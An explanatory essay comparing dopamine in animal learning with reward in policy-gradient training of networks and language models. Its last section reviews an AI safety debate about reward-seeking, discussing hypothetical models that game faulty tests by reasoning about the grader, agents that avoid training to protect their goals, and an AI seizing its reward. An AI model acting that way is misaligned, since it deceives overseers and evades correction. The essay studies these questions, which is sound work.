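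A real animal's choices and outcomes can also overlap. When the food hopper clicks, a rat learns that its last choice led to food and must also decide to go and collect the pellet. These are separate steps in the model, but the receiving neuron must handle both at once.

### A gate on learning

Berke proposes that other signals in the striatum determine what dopamine does there. Part of this proposal, discussed earlier with the work of Mohebi and colleagues, is that nearby cells can trigger dopamine release without a burst of firing in the midbrain. Berke adds evidence from the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Stimulating part of it can trigger dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens even when researchers have silenced the ventral tegmental area. Silencing the same part of the amygdala reduces both dopamine release and motivated behaviour, without apparent change in the firing of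 the dopamine neurons.

Dopamine is the same molecule wherever its release began, so separate sources alone cannot keep its teaching and motivating roles apart. Berke therefore suggests that acetylcholine switches learning on and off. Certain striatal neurons release acetylcholine almost continuously, which suppresses lasting changes in the synapses of D1 neurons. When an unexpected cue appears, the acetylcholine-releasing neurons pause for about 0.15 seconds, just as dopamine neurons fire a burst. Dopamine could strengthen the D1 neurons' synapses during this pause, and at other times would affect only how readily those neurons fire. The length of the pause does not depend on the size of the prediction error. This is consistent with a switch, because dopamine already carries information about the error's size.

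This is the most direct explanation of how a cell could distinguish the two messages. It would also let an animal with high dopamine run towards expected food without learning to overvalue the route. But Berke calls the idea "speculative and incomplete". The same acetylcholine cells would have to both help produce the motivational signal and control when learning happens, and it is not clear that they can.

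Berke also mentions a simpler possibility, that a cell might respond in one way to the amount of dopamine, which would represent value, and in another way to sudden changes in it, which would represent error. He finds this plausible but redundant, because the firing of dopamine neurons already provides an error signal, so the cell would not need to work it out again.

In all of these accounts, an animal's behaviour depends both on what it has learned and on its chemical state when it acts. To be sure whether a rat would climb the barrier, someone who knew the strength of every synapse in its striatum would also need to know how much dopamine was there when the rat had to choose.

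## What does reward do in policy-gradient training?

The Michigan rats set off sooner on the very trial in which they got extra dopamine. To see whether a grader's score could have such an immediate effect on a network, it helps to follow one training step in order. Suppose the task is to write a short program that sorts a list of names:

1. The network takes in the prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
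2. A random draw picks a token according to those probabilities. The network takes in the text so far, including the new token, and computes probabilities for the next one. This continues until the program is complete.
3. A grader, such as a set of tests, scores the complete program. This score is the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares the reward with a baseline, which is often an estimate of the score to expect. The difference is the advantage.
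5. The algorithm changes the weights. If the advantage is positive, the tokens in the program become more likely, and if it is negative, they become less likely.

The reward comes in step 3, after the network has finished acting. It affects the network only in step 5, where it helps determine the size and direction of the weight change.

### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the family of algorithms called REINFORCE, on which later policy-gradient methods build. At the end of each trial, every weight changes by:

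change in weight = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The learning rate sets how far the weights move in one update. In Coddington and colleagues' account of the brain, dopamine corresponds to the learning rate.

The second factor, reward minus baseline, is the simplest form of the advantage. A positive value makes the action more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. If the baseline is an average of recent rewards, as is common, this factor is also a simple kind of reward prediction error.

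The gradient measures how much the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if the weight went up slightly. It is large for weights that strongly influenced the choice and zero for weights that had no influence. It depends on the input, the weights and the action, but not on the reward.

A network takes its likely actions more often, which gives them more chances to be strengthened. The logarithm in the formula corrects for this. Suppose a network takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. In the simplest network, the gradient for its preference for A is 0.1 when it takes A and −0.9 when it takes B. A gets nine times as many updates, but each is a ninth of the size, so if both actions earn the same reward, the updates cancel out on average.

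Here is a full update for a network of this kind. It has a single weight, w, which is its preference for A, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−w). The weight starts at 0, so the probability of A is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The network takes A and the reward is 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.4:

change in preference = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.1

The preference for A rises from 0 to 0.1, and the probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the reward had been 0, the preference would have fallen by 0.1 and the probability to about 0.475.

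Now suppose the reward is 1.5 and the baseline is 1.0:

change in preference = 0.4 × (1.5 − 1.0) × 0.5 = 0.1

The two networks receive the same update because the update depends only on the difference between the reward and the baseline, not on the reward's level. Inspecting the networks afterwards would therefore not reveal which one had earned the larger reward.

The level of reward may matter more in an animal than in a network trained by policy gradient. According to Niv and colleagues' theory of tonic dopamine, a rat that earns more reward per second should do everything faster. But if all of a network's rewards rise by 0.5 and the baseline rises with them, the network learns and behaves exactly as it would have otherwise. A baseline that is a running average takes time to catch up, though, and until it does, almost any action will look better than expected.

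For many graders, the level of the score has no meaning. Companies often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert explains that the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Scores of 3 and 2 imply that about 73% of judgements would favour the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 102.

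### What the baseline is for

Suppose that A always earns a reward of 2 and B always earns 1. The network starts with no preference, and the learning rate is still 0.4. The table gives the change in its preference for A:

| Baseline | If it takes A | If it takes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The average change is the same with both baselines. Williams proved that the average update goes in a direction that increases expected reward with any baseline that does not depend on the action taken. In this example, the gradients for A and B are 0.5 and −0.5, so multiplying both by the same number gives products that average to zero.

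The baseline reduces the noise. Without one, each choice of B makes B more likely, because its reward is positive. Williams points out that an unlucky run of such choices can leave the network permanently stuck on the worse action. With a baseline of 1.5, choosing either action makes A more likely. A reward of 1 for B then makes B less likely, which is one reason not to think of the reward as a treat.

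Williams also extended the method to tasks with many steps and a single reward at the end, as in the sorting example. The algorithm adds up the gradients for all the steps, then multiplies the total by the reward minus the baseline. It can collect the gradients while the network is running because, as Williams notes, they do not depend on the reward.

This method spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did. If a correct sorting program contains a pointless comment, the update makes the comment more likely along with the sorting code. Over many programs, comments that don't affect the score should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their updates should roughly cancel. But this is slow, and Williams found the many-step version "especially slow".

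In Williams's description, every unit in the network receives the reward, somewhat as dopamine spreads through the striatum. But the units use it only to modify their weights, and then the cycle repeats with a new input.

### Clipping in PPO

REINFORCE's gradient estimate applies only to the weights that produced the action. If an algorithm keeps updating on the same batch of outputs, the estimate becomes outdated and the policy can change far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which allows several updates per batch by limiting how much changing the policy can improve the training objective.

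PPO divides an action's new probability by its probability when the network took that action. In the version that worked best in the researchers' tests, the limits on this ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage. Once its probability has risen to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the action no longer changes the weights. If the advantage was negative, this happens when the probability has fallen to 0.4. This method, called clipping, works in only one direction, so if other updates have made an action with a positive advantage less likely, the algorithm can still raise its probability.

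Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. The negative average came from one task, in which the policy without limits became much worse than random. Clipping is therefore very important for stable training, but reward still affects the network through the advantage, and clipping only restricts how the advantage can change the weights.

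### Group comparison in GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm computes:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Other sets of rewards give:

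| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 11, 10, 10, 11 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Subtracting the average reward, as in REINFORCE, cancels any constant added to all the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes their scale, so a grader that awards 10 points for success has the same effect as one that awards 1. A successful answer gets more weight when more of the other answers fail.

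*OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different way to limit policy updates, points out that such numbers depend on the formula used for the standard deviation. The formula that statisticians use for small samples would give about 0.87 instead of 1 in the first three rows. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

In the last two rows, four perfect answers and four failures both produce no update from the reward term, because no answer is better than the others in its group. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the weights can still change in these cases, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. That penalty does not depend on whether the answers succeeded.

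An animal would soon behave differently after four meals than after none, even if it had nothing left to learn. In GRPO, a group in which every answer succeeds mostly wastes computing time. *DAPO* (2025) reports that such groups become more common as a model improves, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. Its method samples extra prompts and discards those that the model always or never answers correctly.

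In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including any reasoning before the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A good first step can therefore earn more credit than a bad last one, but all the scoring still happens after the model has written the solution.

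GRPO is close to REINFORCE. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update from each batch of answers, so the new and old probabilities were equal when the algorithm computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect. Apart from the drift penalty and an adjustment for the length of each answer, the update is REINFORCE with an advantage calculated from the group.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a turning point in reinforcement learning for reasoning. PPO normally needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. For a language model, the critic has to be about as large as the model itself, and it can be unstable when the only reward is a pass or a fail. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward across a group of answers to the same prompt, so the model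 has to write many answers to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but more recent projects often use fewer.

For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model that learned to use software tools through GRPO in a simulated environment. Each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, 512 in all. The model's score on the public part of MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, rose from about 48 to 56. The learning rate was 0.000003, so each batch changed the weights very little. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also reports 16 attempts per prompt, using a variant of GRPO for a model that handles text, images and sound.

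Developers often choose prompts to suit the group comparison. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a project to train a model for olympiad mathematics. The researchers kept only the problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. This left 9,597 problems on which a group of new attempts would probably include both successes and failures.

Reinforcement learning is usually one of several training stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) first trained models on example answers, then used reinforcement learning on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used GRPO to train separate specialist models for different subjects. The final model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists would have given to each token. This stage replaced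 a round of reinforcement learning in the previous version, so reward influenced the final model partly through the specialists.

*DeepSeek-V4* also used the model as its own grader on tasks that simple tests could not check, so the same weights produced both the answer and the score. But the model grades each answer in a separate calculation after writing it, and the score goes to the training algorithm, as any other grader's would.

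All of these models have public weights, and their developers describe the training in unusual detail. They are good evidence that policy-gradient methods are widely used, but they don't show exactly how companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their leading models.

### What happens without a reward

Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights and get the same prompt asking for a program. One copy's grader gives every program a 1, and the other's gives every program a 0. If nothing in the prompt reveals this, both copies compute the same probabilities for the first token. If the random draws also match, they write the same program. The scores can make the copies differ only after the algorithm uses them to update the weights.

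This also holds for training systems that don't strictly separate acting from updating. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* works on many prompts at once and continues training without waiting for all of them to finish. In some systems of this kind, a model's weights may change while it is partway through an answer. The rewards behind that change came from other, completed answers, and they affect the unfinished answer only through the new weights.

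When a deployed model with fixed weights sorts a list of names, it carries out only the first two steps of the training sequence, computing probabilities and writing tokens. Nobody has to score the result. Shen and colleagues list four components in PPO training for language models: the model itself, the critic, the reward model and the reference copy. Only the model itself writes text, so the developers could delete the other three after training without changing how it works.

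A language model that no longer receives a reward signal stops learning from further attempts, but it keeps every skill and tendency that training gave it and is just as likely to use them as before. In contrast, Berridge and Robinson's dopamine-depleted rats stopped eating.

Past rewards can still greatly influence what the model does. A model that received high scores for careful programs may go on writing careful programs for every user. Calling reward "only" a signal for updating weights describes when and how it acts, without limiting how much it can change behaviour in the long run.

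### A prediction error that waits

Some training methods pair an "actor", the network that chooses the actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come at each point in an output. These methods resemble the brain more closely because they use the same temporal-difference error that many neuroscientists think dopamine signals. Schulman and colleagues' version of PPO uses a critic this way, as do many methods for training language models.

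Suppose a model is writing the sorting program, and that a passing program earns 1 and a failing one earns 0. There is usually no discounting within an output, so γ is 1. At the start, the critic estimates the program's value at 0.5. After a sensible first half, the estimate rises to 0.7, but then the model writes a line with a bug and it falls to 0.2. The program fails its tests. The errors are:

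| Part of the program | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible first half | 0.7 − 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Line with the bug | 0.2 − 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Rest of the program | 0 − 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the algorithm uses each error as the advantage for that part, it makes the first half more likely and the faulty line less likely, even though the whole program received zero reward. This is much more precise than giving every part the same advantage, provided the critic's estimates are good. Many systems guard against a poor critic by also adding later errors to each part's advantage. If they add these errors at full weight, the advantage for the first half is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.5, which is the final reward minus the critic's first estimate.

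In both versions, the error changes only weights. It updates the actor to make better actions more likely, and the critic to make its estimates more accurate. PPO collects a whole batch of outputs before it computes any advantages. The model therefore chooses the token after the faulty line with the same weights and no information about the error of −0.5. It may detect the bug from the text it has written, but it could do that equally well without a critic.

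In Collins and Frank's model of the striatum, dopamine also enters the calculation that chooses an action, so it can change behaviour on the same trial. A standard actor-critic has no corresponding term, and an engineer who wanted one would have to feed the prediction error into the calculation that chooses the next action.

How much this separates networks from animals depends on dopamine's immediate effects. The evidence that dopamine immediately affects whether and when an animal acts is stronger than the evidence that it immediately affects how hard the animal works.

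Some networks also compute a prediction of reward while they act. Schulman and colleagues note that the actor and critic can share weights. When they do, training the critic to predict reward also shapes the activations the actor uses to choose an action, so the choice could depend on what the shared part of the network has computed about the likely score. However, this prediction comes from the input and the existing weights, and the reward itself still arrives only after the action.

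## Do networks ever receive reward while they act?

Engineers can give a network its last reward as an input when it chooses its next action. The training algorithm still uses the reward to change the weights, but the reward now also affects the network's activations. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) did this in *RL²* with recurrent networks, which carry some of their activations from one step to the next and so can retain information about earlier steps. At each step the network received the current situation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of an attempt. It kept its activations between attempts while the task stayed the same. The name stands for "reinforcement learning squared", because slow learning in the weights produces a second, faster kind of learning in the activations.

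### A bandit player with frozen weights

The simplest test is a "bandit", a game like a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out with a different, unknown probability. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each with new probabilities and 100 pulls. The network's only inputs were its last action, its last reward and the number of the pull. Because the better arm varied between bandits, always preferring left or right would have scored no better than chance on average. Training therefore favoured weights that made each choice depend on recent rewards. The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits.

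A single activation, h, is enough to show how a network can learn with frozen weights. Suppose that h starts at 0, that the probability of pulling the right arm is 1/(1 + e^−h), and that after each pull:

new h = 0.8 × old h + evidence

The evidence is +1 if the right arm paid or the left arm didn't, and −1 if the left arm paid or the right arm didn't. One run might go like this:

| Pull | Arm | Paid? | h afterwards | Chance of pulling right next |
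|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | No | 1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | Right | Yes | 1.80 | 86% |
| 3 | Right | Yes | 2.44 | 92% |
| 4 | Right | No | 0.95 | 72% |
| 5 | Right | No | −0.24 | 44% |

The network shifts towards the right arm when that arm gives reward and away from it when the rewards stop, although the 0.8 and the rest of the rule never change. Resetting h to 0 would erase everything the network had learned about this bandit, but not its ability to learn about the next one.

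Wang and colleagues' network had 48 recurrent units and learned its own rule during training. It beat two standard bandit algorithms, though not the theoretically optimal method. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance. Duan and colleagues got similar results with more arms. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average, against 49.9 for random choices and 82.8 for an approximation of the optimal method. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned less than the approximation, 438.9 against 463.7.

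### A learner inside the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain contains a learner of this kind. They treat the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, and the connected parts of the striatum and thalamus as one recurrent network. In their account, dopamine's prediction errors slowly adjust the network's synapses over many related tasks. Eventually the network can learn from one reward to the next through changes in its activity, without further synaptic change.

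The proposal would explain why prefrontal neurons keep track of recent choices and rewards, and why practised animals adapt so quickly. In an experiment by Harry Harlow, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and got a new pair every six trials. After long practice, they needed only one trial with each new pair to learn which object hid the food. After training, the simulated network also needed only one trial, even with its weights frozen. However, just 14 of the 50 networks that the researchers trained reached the top level of performance.

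In this theory the network needs information about rewards as an input. The taste of juice could provide it, but so could dopamine. When Wang and colleagues fed their network the prediction error instead of the reward, it behaved much as before. They then simulated an experiment in which blocking dopamine when a lever delivered food made animals prefer that lever less, and stimulating dopamine when the lever failed to deliver food made them prefer it more. Lowering or raising the prediction-error input reproduced both effects with frozen weights. A changed preference after a burst of dopamine therefore doesn't prove that any synapse has changed. The same caution applies to the Michigan rats that repeated a choice after stimulation.

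Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the division between slow and fast learning in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they learned to base their choices on recent rewards. Blocking a common form of synaptic strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, made the mice improve more slowly from session to session, but had no detectable effect on mice that were already experts. Silencing the region's activity on some trials, however, made expert mice largely stop using their reward history on those trials.

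This is good evidence that synaptic change builds the fast learner and that neural activity then runs it. It is weaker evidence about dopamine, because the researchers blocked plasticity rather than dopamine, and other forms of plasticity could have helped the experts. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) adds recordings from four rats that learned a rule about food running out. Early in training, a reward and a disappointment pushed prefrontal activity in opposite directions. Later, both tended to push it towards leaving, as expected if the rats knew that the food was about to run out either way.

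### Networks that are told what to aim for

Some networks receive, as an input, a number for reward they have not yet earned. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a network on recordings of other agents playing games and controlling simulated robots. At each step of a recording, the network learned to predict the next action from recent events and the total reward the agent went on to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this training involves no policy gradient and no critic.

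To use the network, an operator asks for a total score. If the operator asks for 10 and the first action earns 3, the next input is 7, and so on until the game ends. The network's scores closely followed the scores requested, and in one game it could exceed the best score in its training data when asked to.

The network will also play badly if the operator asks for a low score. Its inputs at every step include a number for reward, which strongly affects what it does. But that number works as an instruction, and the network has no general tendency to seek more reward. This clearly shows that a network need not pursue reward just because reward enters its activations.

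Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, gave a network something closer to hunger. Their simulated agent moved between four rooms, which supplied water, food, sleep and work. Its need for each grew by one at every step, up to a maximum. Visiting a room earned a reward equal to the current need for what it supplied, then reset that need to zero. If the maximum was high, the best strategy was to tour all four rooms, which earned 10/3 per step, compared with 1 for moving back and forth between two neighbouring rooms.

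Networks that received their current needs as inputs learned to tour when touring was the best strategy. That was the case in about three-quarters of the runs, but only one network in 41 learned to tour without those inputs. The needs changed what a trained network did without changing its weights, much as κ does in the model of incentive salience. But the network had to learn during training how to act on each need, whereas the Dead Sea rats ran to the salt lever on its first appearance, even though they had never been short of salt before.

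### Scores in the text

People can put a score into a language model's context, the text it is working from, so the model doesn't need a special input for reward. A model that runs its own tests reads the results before it writes more code, and a chatbot reads the user's thanks or complaint before it answers again. Such results and reactions are often what a grader would score, or good evidence of it.

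Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether models can learn from such scores without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. They repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same problem, along with all its earlier answers and a numerical reward for each. In one task, the model had to make 24 from four numbers, and a separate copy of GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards by rating each step. The model solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for choosing the best of many independent answers. Performance fell when the researchers set all the rewards to zero. In another model, they examined attention heads, components that determine which earlier text affects the next word. Of these, 29% responded differently to high-scoring and low-scoring answers, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

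Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that the rewards themselves matter much less than this suggests. When they kept a model's earlier attempts in its context but flipped the scores, so that the best attempts had the worst scores, the model still improved almost as much as with true scores. It also improved with random scores and with no scores. In a stricter comparison, they gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 133 improved whether or not the scores were right, only 14 improved in a way that depended on the true scores, and the other 213 didn't improve.

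The models mostly seem to have imitated what they were shown. Showing one model its earlier programs raised the share of new programs that matched an earlier one from 16% to 34%. Labelling every earlier program a failure lowered this share only from about 31% to 27%. True scores made the model slightly more likely to repeat its best attempt and less likely to repeat its worst, as reinforcement learning would, but the largest effect of a score was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

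Flipping the scores is a better test than setting them all to zero, because flipped scores still vary and only their meaning is wrong. Kwon and colleagues therefore have the stronger evidence on the models they tested. But those models were small or mid-range, and none had been trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues also have one result that imitation alone does not easily explain. When GPT-4.1 had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training, its answers kept improving over 200 scored attempts, while independent answers soon stopped improving.

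### Information about reward and a push to act

A reward in a network's input is information, and its effect depends entirely on how the network was trained. It can lead the network to stop what it was doing. Suppose that a bandit never gives a reward on the same arm twice in a row. A network trained on such bandits would learn to switch arms after each reward. Similarly, a coding agent will usually stop working when it reads that all its tests have passed, and continue if a test has failed.

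Dopamine can invigorate behaviour more directly, by making striatal neurons more likely to fire. This may be why it made the Michigan rats start moving sooner. A standard network has no equivalent mechanism, even if reward is one of its inputs.

Separating information from invigoration is harder in the brain. In the version of Wang and colleagues' model that receives prediction errors, a burst of artificial dopamine gives the network false information, and the network responds as it would to a real reward. The Michigan rats might likewise have set off sooner because the burst made a pellet seem more likely. To rule this out, researchers would have to find a case in which dopamine made an animal work harder while its expectations stayed the same.

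### Can policy-gradient training produce a reward-seeker?

Critics of the view that policy-gradient networks don't pursue reward cite the bandit players as a counterexample. Like any policy-gradient algorithm, the ones that trained these networks only made better-scoring actions more likely. But the trained networks look for the better arm, follow the rewards and switch arms when the rewards stop. So the way a training algorithm uses reward doesn't imply that the trained network will ignore it.

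This objection holds against any claim about policy-gradient training in general, but the bandit players depended on three conditions. They received the reward, or a reliable sign of it, while they could still act on it; they could retain it long enough to use it; and their tasks varied so much that no fixed habit would have scored well. A model that writes one answer to each prompt and never receives its score doesn't meet the first condition, while an agent that works for hours and reads test results along the way may meet all three. Some researchers now create these conditions on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains language models over several attempts at the same task so that they learn to adapt within their context.

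It is also unclear whether such a network's choices follow the reward input or the payout, because the two always match during bandit training. In the simulated dopamine experiment, the researchers changed the reward input without changing the payout, and the network's preference followed the reward input. This resembles the rats that pressed a lever for electrical stimulation, except that the network had no option to alter the signal directly.

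### Is a brain also a series of altered networks?

Another objection is that brains can be described the same way. At any instant, a brain's synapses turn inputs into outputs. A moment later, some synapses have changed slightly, and the altered brain handles the next inputs. On this description, the brain at any one moment doesn't receive reward either. It only inherits the changes that earlier rewards made, as a language model does after a weight update.

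The best reply is that a brain carries much more than changed synapses from one moment to the next. When a rat gets a pellet, the taste, the memory of pressing the lever and the intention to press it again all persist as neural activity while its synapses change. In ordinary language-model training, the model begins its next prompt with new weights and none of the activations from its last answer. It keeps only what the weight update preserves, and the update loses a lot, including the level of the reward.

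This reply describes how people usually train networks, but it applies less well to long-running agents. RL² already kept its activations across attempts, and *METTA* (2026) gives an agent one memory for the current attempt and another that lasts across attempts. Language-model agents can keep notes, test results and user comments in their context throughout a job. The weights in these examples normally stay fixed while the agent works, but that is changing. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that adapt after deployment through their context, their weights or both, and suggests that reinforcement learning can improve how they use retained experience.

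An agent of this last kind could read that its previous attempt had scored well, while running on weights that the same score had just changed. It would then no longer differ from the rat in continuity. Its memory might still be narrower, since a page of notes records less than a brain's continuing activity, and it would still have no equivalent of dopamine's direct effect on how readily neurons fire.

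## Does the difference make networks less likely to seek reward?

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that policy-gradient training is unlikely to produce a network that cares mainly about reward. Turner uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can't have both. Such a coding model would choose full marks for an empty file over a zero for a working program. A model could fall well short of that and still choose its answers by what it predicts a grader will accept. An argument against the first kind of reward-seeking may therefore give little reason to doubt the second.

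### Reward strengthens what led to it

Turner imagines someone eating pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. Most of these were about the friends, the nearby pizza shop and the slice on the plate. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, making the person slightly more interested in reward, but the signal does not create the thought.

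Turner's other example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it succeeds, a person presses a button that delivers reward, which updates the robot's network. While the robot works, its network is processing information about the rubbish and the bin, so the updates strengthen computations such as "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". Even if the robot later finds out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Similarly, if the robot had always worked in a blue room, nobody would expect it to tidy up in order to make the walls blue.

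Sam Ringer's comparison with breeding dogs leads to the similar conclusion that training keeps behaviour that scored well, regardless of what produced it. Ringer cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game called CoinRun. During training, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and reaching it earned reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the network kept running to the right. Training did not favour going for the coin over going right, because both had scored equally well.

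These examples show that a network trained on reward need not end up pursuing it. But Ringer's stronger conclusion, that a network will not learn to aim for reward because it never receives it as input, doesn't follow. A student who gets no marks until the end of a course can still write what she thinks the examiner wants. To aim at something, a network needs a way to represent it, which it can learn from text. Neither the CoinRun network nor Turner's robot had text to learn from.

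### The argument from selection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Turner that a policy of choosing whatever will be rewarded tends to score better than one of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first. The two policies would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which it seldom does.

This could happen in GRPO, a training method that compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model practises on 100 programming problems, and 10 of them have a faulty test that rejects correct programs. On the other 90, the model passes every time, whether it just tries to write a correct program or works out what the test will accept. Since every answer gets the same reward, these problems produce no update from the reward and strengthen neither approach. On a faulty problem, one answer out of four might take the test into account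 and pass. Training then strengthens everything in that answer, including any reasoning about the test, so the 10 faulty problems determine which approach the reward reinforces.

However, at least one answer in the group has to take the test into account. If none does, all four fail and the model learns nothing. Networks often miss available rewards for this reason. If a glitch in a game gave a million points, but only after an exact sequence of 300 moves, a network would almost certainly never make those moves, so training could not reinforce them.

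Mathematicians have proved that certain learning algorithms eventually find the highest-scoring policy, but Turner points out that the proofs assume very thorough exploration. If cocaine were extremely rewarding and available only on the other side of the world, a learner that met the assumptions would eventually travel there to take it. A real agent could not explore that thoroughly, because trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

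Christiano thought Turner's argument would also rule out things that networks do learn. GPT-3, an early language model, presumably began by tracking which words occur together. If training could only strengthen computations that a network already performs, GPT-3 could not have started to use the meanings of words. Turner answered that training does build new computations, but builds the ones that help the network make its current decision. A network learning to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls. It doesn't need to represent the part of the computer where its reward is stored, because that would not help it choose which way to turn. This answer is convincing for mazes, but much less so for the faulty tests, where knowing about the grader does help the model choose.

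Turner also suggested that an agent might protect the goals it already has. Suppose an agent has learned to want raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and discovers a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it understands that eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries, it may stay out of the maze, as a person might refuse a first dose of an addictive drug. A critic objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the higher reward, and would seek it. This objection assumes that the agent already values reward, which is the point in dispute. A more practical difficulty is that the agent would need to understand its training and control what it tries. In ordinary language-model training, developers choose the prompts, so the model's only option is to avoid certain kinds of answer.

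Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms relate to AI, would soften Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". In a learner's first few successes, completing the task and receiving reward usually go together. The learner may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both to different degrees, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. He also notes that training may not select a policy that scores slightly higher, since other features of the training algorithm may favour a different one.

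Another commenter on Turner's essay found it plausible that a learner would settle on the task if reward and task differed only in extreme cases, such as an AI seizing control of its own reward, but less plausible if they always differed slightly. When people rate a model's answers, for example, the model can almost always get a slightly higher rating by considering what the rater will like. If so, training continues to push the model towards seeking reward long after its first successes. The outcome probably depends on how often reward and task differ, and on whether the model has already found a way to exploit the difference.

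### Evolution as a precedent

Turner's reply to the selection argument also appeals to evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for passing on their genes, but people use contraception and few try to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting agents for something therefore doesn't guarantee agents that pursue it. One counterexample is enough to establish this, but we can't infer from it how often selection fails to produce such agents.

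Christiano thinks people come closer to pursuing genetic fitness than Turner suggests. Many people strongly want healthy children and grandchildren, and further selection would probably strengthen that desire. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* also rejects the usual argument, calling the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness a technically incorrect shorthand and the premise that humans failed to pursue fitness misleading at best.

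Genetic fitness was also a strange goal for an early human, because nobody had the concept. Many people have it now, but few of them donate sperm or eggs, which would be an easy way to have more descendants. Understanding what selection favoured is evidently not enough to make someone want it. However, evolution has had only a few generations to favour people who knew about genetic fitness and acted on that knowledge, while a language model may get thousands of updates after it has learned what a grader is.

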